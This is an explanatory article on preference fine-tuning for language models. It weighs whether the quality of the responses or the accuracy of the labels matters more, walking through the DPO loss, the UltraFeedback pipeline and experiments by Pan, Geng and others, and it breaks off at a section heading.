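# Response quality and label accuracy in preference data: which matters more for the trained model

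## What a preference pair is made of and how a model learns from it

Developers build a language model in two broad phases. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three kinds of work: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates example responses; preference fine-tuning, where it learns from comparisons between responses; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

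Preference fine-tuning trains a model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label indicating which response is better. People or models write the responses and judge them. A team with a fixed budget can pay for stronger models to write the responses or for more careful judgments of the responses it already has. Researchers disagree about which improves the trained model more.

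Judging the responses in a preference pair can cost far more than writing them. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a pair with a human label at about 1.30 dollars, and that of a pair both written and judged by models at about one cent. Nearly all of that cent went to the judging. For some 105,000 pairs about general helpfulness, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the text for 15.56 dollars. A 32-billion-parameter model then judged the pairs for 1,052.67 dollars, largely because it voted 32 times on each one to average out random error. A single vote per pair would have cost about 33 dollars. At the same list prices, the larger model could have written the same amount of text for about 93 dollars. Using the larger model to write the text and judging each pair once would therefore have cost roughly an eighth of the actual total. Whether that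 would have been a good trade would have to be tested.

The study compared human and synthetic data. Synthetic pairs brought most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Human pairs on helpfulness overtook them only at a budget of $13,000, and only for two of the three base models. Because the human and synthetic sets differ in both their responses and their labels, a team can't tell from this result whether to pay for better responses or more accurate labels.

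### How a preference dataset comes about

Most open research on this question uses data from one pipeline or its descendants. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built the original, and Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, added the rule that turns its scores into pairs. Together the steps are:

1. **Prompts.** Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, covering chat, ordinary language tasks and questions designed to elicit false answers.
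2. **Candidate responses.** For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ran from GPT-4 down to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. Each model also received a randomly drawn instruction about how to behave, for more variety. A model that writes candidate responses is a generator.
3. **Scores.** GPT-4 read the prompt with all four responses at once and gave each response a score from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. GPT-4 is the judge here; in other datasets the judge may be a person or a reward model.
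4. **Pairing.** Tunstall and colleagues averaged the four scores. The response with the highest mean became the chosen response, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected response.

The last step therefore discards half of the responses that GPT-4 scored. Tunstall and colleagues picked the rejected response at random instead of taking the lowest-scoring one because they wanted variety and a harder training task. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, still train on the resulting set, which has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs.

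Later pipelines changed where the responses come from. *Tulu 3* (2024) used newer models to generate them and, for some prompts, took one of the responses from the model it was about to train. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more deliberate method, which pairs responses from a fairly strong model with much worse ones. Judging responses at this scale can be expensive. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of scoring the Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o at about 10,000 dollars.

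### From labels to a trained model

Preference training normally starts from a model that has already been through SFT, which takes a prompt and an example response and raises the probability that the model assigns to that response. SFT has no way to mark a response as bad, so a mediocre example makes the model more likely to write mediocre responses. SFT is still hard to skip. When Tunstall and colleagues ran preference training on a base model without it, the model learned almost nothing.

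A preference label holds less information than an example response, since it gives only an order. To get from orders to something a model can optimize, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

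$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the rewards are equal, the label is a coin toss. If they lie 1 apart, the better response wins 73% of the time, and if they lie 3 apart, 95%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Two excellent responses and two terrible ones have the same label probabilities if their rewards differ by the same amount, so labels alone don't show how good either response is. The formula also implies that pairs with similar rewards are mislabeled more often than pairs with very different rewards, even when the judge is the same.

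The older way to use such labels has two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, which scores responses to prompts, to give chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones. The developer then trains the language model with reinforcement learning, usually using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. Cui and colleagues used UltraFeedback in this way.

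Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the separate reward model was unnecessary. For any reward function, the best language model under that penalty has an exact formula, and the formula can run backwards: the reward of a response equals a constant times the logarithm of how much more likely the optimized model makes it than the starting model does, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry compares two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss for the language model itself, the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, averaged over all pairs:

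$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w)}{q(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l)}{q(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $p(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to response $y$ given the prompt, and $q(y)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. $\beta$ sets how strongly the method resists drift from the reference. The logarithms are natural.

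Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value in *Zephyr*, and the reference model gives a pair log-probabilities of −40 (chosen) and −38 (rejected). Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.69$. If the model gives −35 and −43 after some updates, the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 5 and the rejected one's has fallen by 5. The bracket is then $0.1 \times (5 + 5) = 1$, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

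The loss would be just as low if the chosen response's log-probability had dropped to −45 and the rejected response's to −53. DPO's loss falls as the difference between the two widens, which can happen even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Geng and colleagues saw both probabilities fall in some of their runs.

Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight that grows the more the model's ranking contradicts the label. In the example, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 as the model comes to agree with the label. If the label had been reversed, the weight would have been 0.73, so a wrong label gets the most weight when the model ranks the two responses correctly.

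With a reward model and PPO, the responses in the preference pairs train only the reward model, and the language model then learns from text it writes itself. DPO directly adjusts the probabilities the language model gives to the responses in the pairs, so their quality should matter more under DPO. Nearly all the experiments on the question use DPO. The choice of method also has a modest effect. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model both ways on five datasets, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average.

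### What "better data" can mean

"Data quality" is too broad a term for this subject, and several narrower terms are more useful. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) groups disagreement among annotators, the distinguishability of the two responses, and label errors under "data quality".

Absolute quality is how good a response is, regardless of what it is paired with. The gap, sometimes called the delta, is the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected response. On a ten-point scale, a pair scored 9 and 7 has the same gap as a pair scored 5 and 3, but much higher absolute quality.

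A response is on-policy if the model in training wrote it, and off-policy if another model did. Rafailov and colleagues had on-policy data in mind when they presented DPO, with both responses sampled from the SFT model, whereas UltraFeedback is off-policy for almost any model that trains on it. The distinction is a little less clear for responses sampled once, before training, because the model changes after writing them. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses "on-policy sampling" only for methods that keep drawing new responses from the current version of the model.

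Label accuracy is the share of pairs whose label correctly marks the better response. For most prompts, nobody knows which response is truly better, so every study uses a substitute for the truth, and which one varies a good deal between studies.

People often disagree about which response is better, even though their judgments are the obvious standard for checking labels. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses. Ties were allowed, so random guesses would agree a third of the time. The students agreed with each other on 55% to 58% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student on 59.7%, and with the majority of the three on 68.6%. A judge that agrees with one person only 60% of the time may therefore be about as good as a second person. For reasoning questions, the same team had a better standard, because an expert could work out the right answer and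 check the verdicts against it.

Other studies use a model as the standard. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, relabelled UltraFeedback with a reward model called PairRM and treated its labels as the ground truth, which makes every label correct by definition. Geng and colleagues tested the size rule, which labels the larger model's response as better without anyone reading either response, and found that it matched GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of pairs. The same paper cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time, so the rule's agreement with humans could be quite different. Tajwar and colleagues assume a true reward function behind the preference data, a common assumption in theoretical work.

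Consistency is no substitute for any of these. The judge that Banerjee and colleagues used gave the same verdict in about 92% of its repeated votes on helpfulness pairs, but a judge with a fixed bias, such as a preference for long responses, would also give consistent verdicts.

### Why responses and labels are hard to separate

In an UltraFeedback-style pipeline, the judge determines which responses go into a pair and then orders them. Improving the judge can therefore change the responses as well as the labels, so comparing the trained models would not isolate the effect of label accuracy.

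Suppose four candidate responses have true scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the judge scores the best one as a 6 and the others correctly. The 7 then has the highest score and becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is picked at random from the other three. If it is the 9, the label is wrong. If it is the 5 or the 3, the label is right, but the chosen response is still worse than the best one available, and checking the labels would not reveal the problem.

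| | Correct labels | Average true score of chosen response | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge scores all four correctly | 3 in 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Judge scores the 9 as a 6 | 2 in 3 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Same error, wrong labels corrected afterwards | 3 in 3 | 7.7 | 2.7 |

One scoring error has lowered label accuracy, absolute quality and the gap together. In the last row, a perfect second judge checks the finished pairs and reverses the wrong labels. Accuracy returns to 100%, but most of the lost quality is not recovered, because in two cases out of three the 9 was never in the pair. If a team switches to a better judge and gets a better model, it therefore cannot tell from this alone whether the labels or the selection of responses helped. The effect of an error also depends on which responses the judge confuses. If the judge had confused the 5 with the 3, the chosen response would still have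 been the 9, every label would have been right, and the mistake would have had no effect.

Improving the responses can also unintentionally make the labels less accurate. If the team replaces its weak generators with strong ones, the four candidates might score 9, 8.5, 8.5 and 8. The responses are better, but the smaller gaps between them make comparisons harder, so the same judge makes more mistakes.

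Some designs avoid part of the problem. With fixed pairs, one generator writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, so no judge has to pick between them. Other designs keep the same pairs and change only the labels.

### Four views of what matters

- Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue from a formula for the policy that DPO converges to, and from experiments, that the quality of the chosen response largely decides the result and that the rejected response matters much less.
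- Geng and colleagues hold that the gap is enough: a model can improve from pairs in which even the chosen response is no better than what it already writes.
- For Tajwar and colleagues the source of the responses is what counts, and they recommend sampling from the model in training, above all when the best responses are ones it seldom produces.
- Ivison and colleagues conclude that getting the choice between the responses right matters more than how good the responses are.

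## The view that the quality of the preferred response decides the result

If Pan and colleagues are right, a team training with DPO should focus on improving the chosen responses, and the rejected ones only need to differ enough from them for the model to learn something. Their case rests on a formula and experiments with one 8-billion-parameter model.

### The model that DPO converges to

Take a single prompt. Let $w(y)$ be the share of its pairs in which $y$ is the chosen response, and $l(y)$ the share in which $y$ is the rejected one. Pan and colleagues assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these two distributions, and they find the minimum of the DPO loss by differentiating it. Comparing two responses at a time leads to the same result with less algebra:

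1. Pick any two responses, $a$ and $b$. Pairs with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected make up a share $w(a)\,l(b)$ of the data, and pairs the other way round make up $w(b)\,l(a)$. The odds of $a$ beating $b$ are therefore $\frac{w(a)\,l(b)}{w(b)\,l(a)}$.
2. The difference inside the DPO loss, $\beta \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \beta \log \frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$, works as a prediction of the logarithm of these odds. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes DPO in this way too, as a method for predicting preferences. The loss is lowest when the prediction is exactly right.
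3. The prediction is right for every two responses if $\beta \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ equals $\log \frac{w(y)}{l(y)}$ plus a constant.
4. Dividing by $\beta$ and removing the logarithms gives the result:

$$p(y) \propto \left(\frac{w(y)}{l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} q(y)$$

A response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. A smaller $\beta$ makes the change larger.

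Suppose there are only three possible responses, the rejected responses come from the reference model, and $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reference model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen ÷ rejected | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The trained model reproduces the chosen distribution exactly, and would do so with any other numbers, because $l$ and $q$ are the same and cancel. Pan and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones it trained on.

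That conclusion depends a lot on $\beta$. The team used 0.1 in its own runs, which raises the ratios to the tenth power and puts nearly all the probability on C. If C is the best response, the model would do better than the average chosen response. The formula therefore allows some gains from weak chosen responses, which Geng and colleagues report.

The independence assumption also matters, because in real data, whether a judge chooses a response depends on the response it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO generally has no explicit formula for its optimum. Suppose all the pairs for a prompt contain the same two responses, A wins three-quarters of the time, and the reference model finds both equally likely. At $\beta = 1$, the true minimum of the DPO loss gives A a probability of 75%. The formula also favors A, but overstates its probability at 90%.

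### Why the rejected response might matter less

In the formula, halving how often a response appears as rejected has the same effect as doubling how often it appears as chosen. The formula itself gives no extra weight to chosen responses, so the claim that they matter more needs a further argument.

Pan and colleagues argue that good chosen responses include very few bad ones, so the ratio for a bad response is close to zero anyway. If a bad response makes up 0.1% of the chosen responses, its ratio is 0.005 when it makes up 20% of the rejected ones and 0.0025 when it makes up 40%. The model avoids it in both cases. They accept that the two distributions must differ, since the model would learn nothing from identical ones. They think large gaps have a good reputation because a team that picks from more candidates gets a better chosen response as well as a wider gap.

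Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) had already offered a different argument, based on single updates, in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*. If the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities are similar in size and nearly orthogonal, a DPO update changes both log-probabilities by similar amounts. A chosen response that is ten times as likely as the rejected one therefore changes in probability about ten times as much. The assumption about gradients roughly held for 16 responses that GPT-2 Large wrote to one prompt. Morimura and colleagues also point out that a model has many good ways to answer, so suppressing one by mistake leaves the others, while promoting a bad response takes probability away from all of them.

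### Responses that are missing from the data

Pan and colleagues also prove that a DPO update doesn't directly change the probability of a response that never appears in the preference data, however good the response is. If a response does appear, its probability rises when it wins more often than the current model's ranking predicts. A response that wins 80% of its comparisons becomes more likely if the model predicted 60%, and less likely if the model predicted 90%. DPO therefore can't directly train a model to write excellent responses if the dataset contains none.

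The proof treats every response as a separate item with its own score. A neural network computes all the scores from the same parameters, so changing one score also changes others. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), whose team shares two members with the first, proved the same theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* and then tested a real language model. For each of 64 prompts, they trained the model for one step on a single pair. The chosen response became more likely, and so did a paraphrase of it that was not in the data. The probability of an unrelated response to the same prompt hardly changed. So a model can learn to write responses it has never seen, at least if they resemble the chosen ones.

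This spillover can also be harmful. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the chosen refusals to harmful answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that a model has already minimized the loss for a pair if it gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one a probability of 0. The loss doesn't determine where the remaining 0.9 goes, so good chosen responses don't guarantee that the model will write anything like them.

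### When DPO turns into supervised fine-tuning

The theoretical case that the quality of the chosen response decides the result is strongest when a person or a better model writes the chosen responses in advance and the model being trained keeps generating new rejected ones. Pan and colleagues show that DPO in this setting is close to plain SFT on the chosen responses.

If $\beta$ is small, the weight of a DPO update is close to one half for every pair. If each response is also rejected exactly as often as the model writes it, the downward pushes on the rejected responses cancel out on average, because probabilities must sum to 1 and pushing one response down lifts all the others. This leaves the upward push on the chosen responses, which is what SFT does, plus a weak pull toward the reference model.

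The cancellation requires rejected responses freshly sampled from the current model and weights that stay near one half. In the earlier worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight had dropped to 0.27 after some updates. The match with SFT should therefore be closest early in training.

### Experiments with five quality tiers

Pan and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and, in separate runs, 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public dataset of conversations. They gathered responses from several sources and scored them with one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Each prompt had five responses, which they called best, high, medium, low and worst. On UltraFeedback, the mean scores of these tiers were −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54.

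One set of runs always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response, while another always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen response. The table gives the UltraFeedback results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The score is the trained model's win percentage, corrected for length. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7.

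| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the chosen response moved the score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved it by only 2.9, even though the rejected responses varied more in quality (5.3 points of reward, against 4.0 for the chosen ones). Per point of reward, changing the chosen response moved the score about five times as much. The pattern was similar but smaller on Open Assistant 2. Better chosen responses raised the score from 15.2 to 20.9, while the scores for different rejected responses lay between 19.2 and 20.9 in no clear order.

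Changing only one response in a pair also changes the gap, so the team built more UltraFeedback sets to separate the two. With a gap of about 3.5, raising the mean score of the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. With a gap of about 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 added 7.1 points. (Keeping the gap constant means improving the rejected responses as well, so strictly speaking these are gains from better pairs.)

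Another experiment isolated the effect of the reward gap by keeping the chosen responses identical and swapping in worse rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points on the benchmark, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. Each extra point of reward in the chosen responses therefore raised the benchmark score by 2.3 to 4.0 points, while each extra point of gap raised it by 0.3 to 0.9. The paper also reports a larger effect for the gap, 3.0 to 4.6 points, from a comparison in which it describes chosen quality as constant. However, the chosen responses in the sets with the wider gap scored 0.6 to 1.4 points higher, so the comparison with identical chosen responses is better evidence. No set had an average gap below 1.3, so the results provide little evidence about pairs of nearly equal quality.

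The team also tested the link with SFT. Continued SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO with the same chosen responses and fresh rejected responses from the model scored 37.6. With Open Assistant 2 data, SFT scored 18.7 and DPO 19.0. The two methods differed by less than one point on each of the four other benchmarks.

Perhaps the strongest evidence for the view is that SFT on the best responses alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 23.1 points, compared with 23.8 for ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses. SFT still needed a reward model to select the best responses. On other tests, the rejected responses seem to have helped. Ordinary DPO beat continued SFT by 3.2 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by 3.3 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and by 5.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests for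 common misconceptions. The SFT runs used a higher learning rate, which may explain some of these gaps.

### Mixing in the model's own responses

Pan and colleagues also replaced some of the UltraFeedback pairs with partly on-policy ones. The AlpacaEval 2 scores were:

| Mean score of chosen responses | No on-policy pairs | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| −4.18 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

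They conclude that on-policy data helps when the chosen responses are already good but cannot make up for poor ones. The baseline in the bottom row looks wrong. Its score of 25.8 is for chosen responses from the low tier, but the mean of −4.18 is for the medium tier, which scored 26.7. With 26.7 as the baseline, the gain shrinks to 1.0 point at most, which would fit their conclusion even better.

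It is less clear that the gain in the top row comes from the responses being on-policy, because mixing could also improve the chosen responses. For each selected prompt, the team sampled eight responses from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. If it beat the existing chosen response, it replaced that response, which then became the rejected one. However, the TruthfulQA score fell by about 2 points in the same runs.

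### Filtering out poor responses and rewriting prompts

Morimura and colleagues had already turned the idea into a training method, filtered DPO, in 2024. It needs a reward model, which they trained on the same preference pairs. Before each pass through the data, the language model writes its own response to every prompt. If the reward model scores this response above the chosen one, the method drops the pair. As the language model improves, a chosen response therefore needs a higher score for its pair to stay in the dataset.

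"Filtered Direct Preference Optimization" tests its method on small models from the Pythia family. In one experiment, the chosen response was the best of 16 samples in half of the pairs and the better of two in the other half. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did about as well with filtered DPO on this mixture as with ordinary DPO on the best-of-16 pairs alone. On a dataset of helpful conversations from Anthropic, filtering raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against its own SFT version from 54% to 63%, with GPT-4o as the judge. Ordinary DPO did worse on the mixed data while PPO with a reward model did not, as one would expect if response quality matters more under DPO.

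These experiments can't separate the effect of the chosen responses' quality from the effect of the score gap between chosen and rejected responses. For the smallest model, choosing the best of 16 responses instead of the better of two raised the mean score of the chosen responses by 1.2 points, but it also widened the mean gap from 1.0 to 1.8.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) argues that unclear prompts limit how good the chosen responses can be. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite UltraFeedback prompts that led to weak responses, and let the model answer again. After DPO on the new data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 18.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.9 for the original prompts. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved less, from 13.0 to 14.6. Filtering the original pairs by reward lowered the Llama model's score to 9.0, so discarding weak data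 does not always help.

Clearer prompts improved both the best and the worst responses that the model produced, and Lee and colleagues believe both changes helped. They think the model soon learns to separate a very poor rejected response from the chosen one, which reduces the pair's weight in training. By contrast, Pan and colleagues found that on UltraFeedback, the worst rejected responses gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 score.

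### How far the evidence goes

The advantage of the chosen response is much larger on AlpacaEval 2 than elsewhere. For the UltraFeedback runs with five tiers, the table shows the difference between the highest and the lowest score on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Chosen response varied | Rejected response varied |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | 3.4 | 2.3 |
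| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| IFEval | 1.6 | 1.4 |

On mathematics and instruction-following, the rejected response mattered about as much as the chosen one. AlpacaEval 2 is the only one of the five benchmarks in which a language model judges which answer is better. A reward model and a language-model judge may well give higher scores for the same features, such as tone or layout, and a model that learns these features from its chosen responses would do particularly well on AlpacaEval 2.

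"Quality" in these experiments also means the score from a single reward model. Pan and colleagues argue that responses from so many sources need a common scale. They also compared the reward model with a language-model judge. The two disagreed on 10,000 prompts, and data selected by the reward model produced better models, although the paper gives no figures. This supports their choice of judge, but it also suggests that judgments matter, because they varied the judge.

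The results of Kim and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about relying on a reward model. They used the same starting model and repeatedly replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the highest-scoring of 16 new samples, unless the existing response scored higher. After two rounds, the model beat ordinary DPO on 58.6% of new prompts, as judged by the same reward model. However, it scored 68.6 on IFEval, compared with 76.2 for ordinary DPO, and 77.0 on GSM8K, compared with 80.5. Kim and colleagues see no consistent sign that the model exploited flaws in the reward model, but the lower IFEval score suggests that it followed instructions less well. The extra training in the second round may have contributed to the lower scores.

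The five-tier and gap experiments never vary label accuracy, which is their most important limitation for choosing between better responses and better labels. The reward model that defines quality also determines which response is chosen, so every label is correct by its standard. The experiments compare the effect of the chosen response's quality with that of the rejected response's, and cannot show whether either matters more than correct labels. Label accuracy also affects chosen quality, because a wrong label puts the worse response in the chosen position. In the three-response example, reversing one label in five would change the chosen distribution from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.26, 0.3 and 0.44. A team that believes chosen quality is decisive therefore has a reason to care about labels too. Finding out how much takes an experiment that changes labels and responses separately, as the component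 study AIR does.

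## The view that the difference between the two responses is enough

Pan and colleagues doubt that DPO can make a model write much better responses than the chosen ones in its training data, but it did in a series of experiments by Geng and colleagues. If the difference between the two responses is enough, a team can stop paying for strong models to generate them. It can also save money on judging if the larger model's response is the better one often enough.

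### The delta learning hypothesis

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the utility of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Utility can stand for human preference or for anything else the developer wants more of. The hypothesis concerns pairs in which the chosen response has the higher utility, $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$. According to Geng and colleagues, there are natural pairs of this kind for which two things are true:

1. The chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it hurts the model or at best does nothing.
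2. Preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen response.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so one good example would confirm it, but a failed run would not refute it. For a team building a dataset, how common these pairs are and how to recognize them matter more than whether they exist.

### Experiments with weak responses

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback and removed every response from a generator rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers. This excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B. The best remaining generator, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1,091, lower than Llama 3.2 3B (1,103) and Llama 3.1 8B (1,176), the two models they wanted to train. They trained each model in two ways, with SFT on the chosen responses and with DPO on the pairs.

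In a second experiment, the 8B model wrote the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts itself and the 3B model wrote the rejected ones. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

| Student | Pairs | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO | DPO, labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback, weak generators | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback, weak generators | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | – |
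| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

SFT lowered the average every time and DPO raised it. The UltraFeedback runs are weaker evidence than they look because GPT-4 still decided which response was better. The best of several weak responses may also beat what the student would have written for that prompt. The second experiment avoids both problems because the chosen response is the student's own and nobody judges the pairs. Its gain of 0.4 points is small enough that chance could explain part of it. However, the student improved on seven of the eight benchmarks, and reversing the labels lowered the average by 0.7.

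A third experiment produced a much larger effect by defining utility as the number of bold section headings in a response, which a program can count. Geng and colleagues collected 16,384 training examples with exact numbers of headings and trained the 3B model, which wrote 5.9 headings on average when a prompt asked for bold sections.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
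| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

None of the student's training responses in the DPO runs had more than three headings, yet it learned to write 81. The change must have come indirectly, through the network's shared parameters, and this effect can evidently be very large.

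This kind of training can also go too far. In one sample answer, the trained model put nearly every word in bold, which counts as a success by the chosen measure but is useless to a reader. The pairs trained the model to use more bold text, and nothing in them discouraged using too much.

### Replacing the Tülu 3 data

The most practical test started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, the same model that Pan and colleagues used. The original Tülu 3 data contains responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses and labels. One small model wrote all the responses labeled as chosen, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote all those labeled as rejected, following the size rule. When the larger of the two models had 3 billion parameters, generating the new data took about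 6% as much computation as generating the original data.

The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks. The student scored 57.2 before preference training.

| Pairs | Chosen generator's own score | Rejected generator's own score | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
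| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 |

The best set of small-model pairs did as well as the original data, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). The 0.4-point difference in performance is best read as a tie, particularly since the best setup's result is the best of five random seeds. Tülu 3 was also the best of several seeds.

The recipe worked about equally well with another model and another training method. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 improved from 50.0 to 55.0 with the same Qwen generators, and to 54.8 with Olmo 2's own preference data. The Tülu student scored 62.4 when trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Relabelling the best dataset with GPT-4o made little difference to the average score.

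The chosen responses may have been better than the student's. Qwen 2.5 3B and the student have nearly the same average, but Qwen does better on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 against the student's 31.2. The student gained an average of 8.1 points on those seven benchmarks and 2.6 on the other four. This could be because it learned mostly from a better model, but the original Tülu 3 data produced almost the same split (7.5 and 2.8), so these may be the benchmarks that preference training improves most.

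The pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B are a clearer case. The 1.5B model scores 66.2 on GSM8K, well below the student's 76.0, but the student still improved to 79.8 after training on these pairs.

The team read some of the Qwen pairs and found no single way in which the larger model was always better. Sometimes it gave more detail, or showed its reasoning where the smaller model wrote only an answer. In other pairs it was right and the smaller model was wrong, as in a problem about how many of 30 cupcakes are left after everyone in a class has taken one. The 3B model counted 24 children and two adults and answered 4, while the 1.5B model forgot the adults and answered 6.

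### How large the gap has to be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair and trained the Tülu student on all of them. To measure the gaps, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from every model from 1 to 5.

Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. That data and the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B all have gaps above 0.55, which may be why they perform alike.

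The chosen response's own quality still mattered at the low end. With Qwen 1.5B as the chosen generator, the student gained less than the size of the gap would suggest, probably because that model is so much weaker than the student. Once the chosen generator was about as good as the student, stronger ones added little. SFT showed a different pattern. It helped only if the generator was stronger than the student, and it kept improving as the generator did. The best DPO run with chosen responses from the 3B model even beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. (The student had already been through SFT on strong responses, so it may have had little left to gain from more.)

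For a team with a limited budget, this suggests generating the chosen responses with a model about as good as the student and the rejected responses with a clearly worse one. The exact threshold of 0.55 probably won't apply to other setups, because it depends on GPT-4o's scoring and on a single student.

### Why two bad teachers can help

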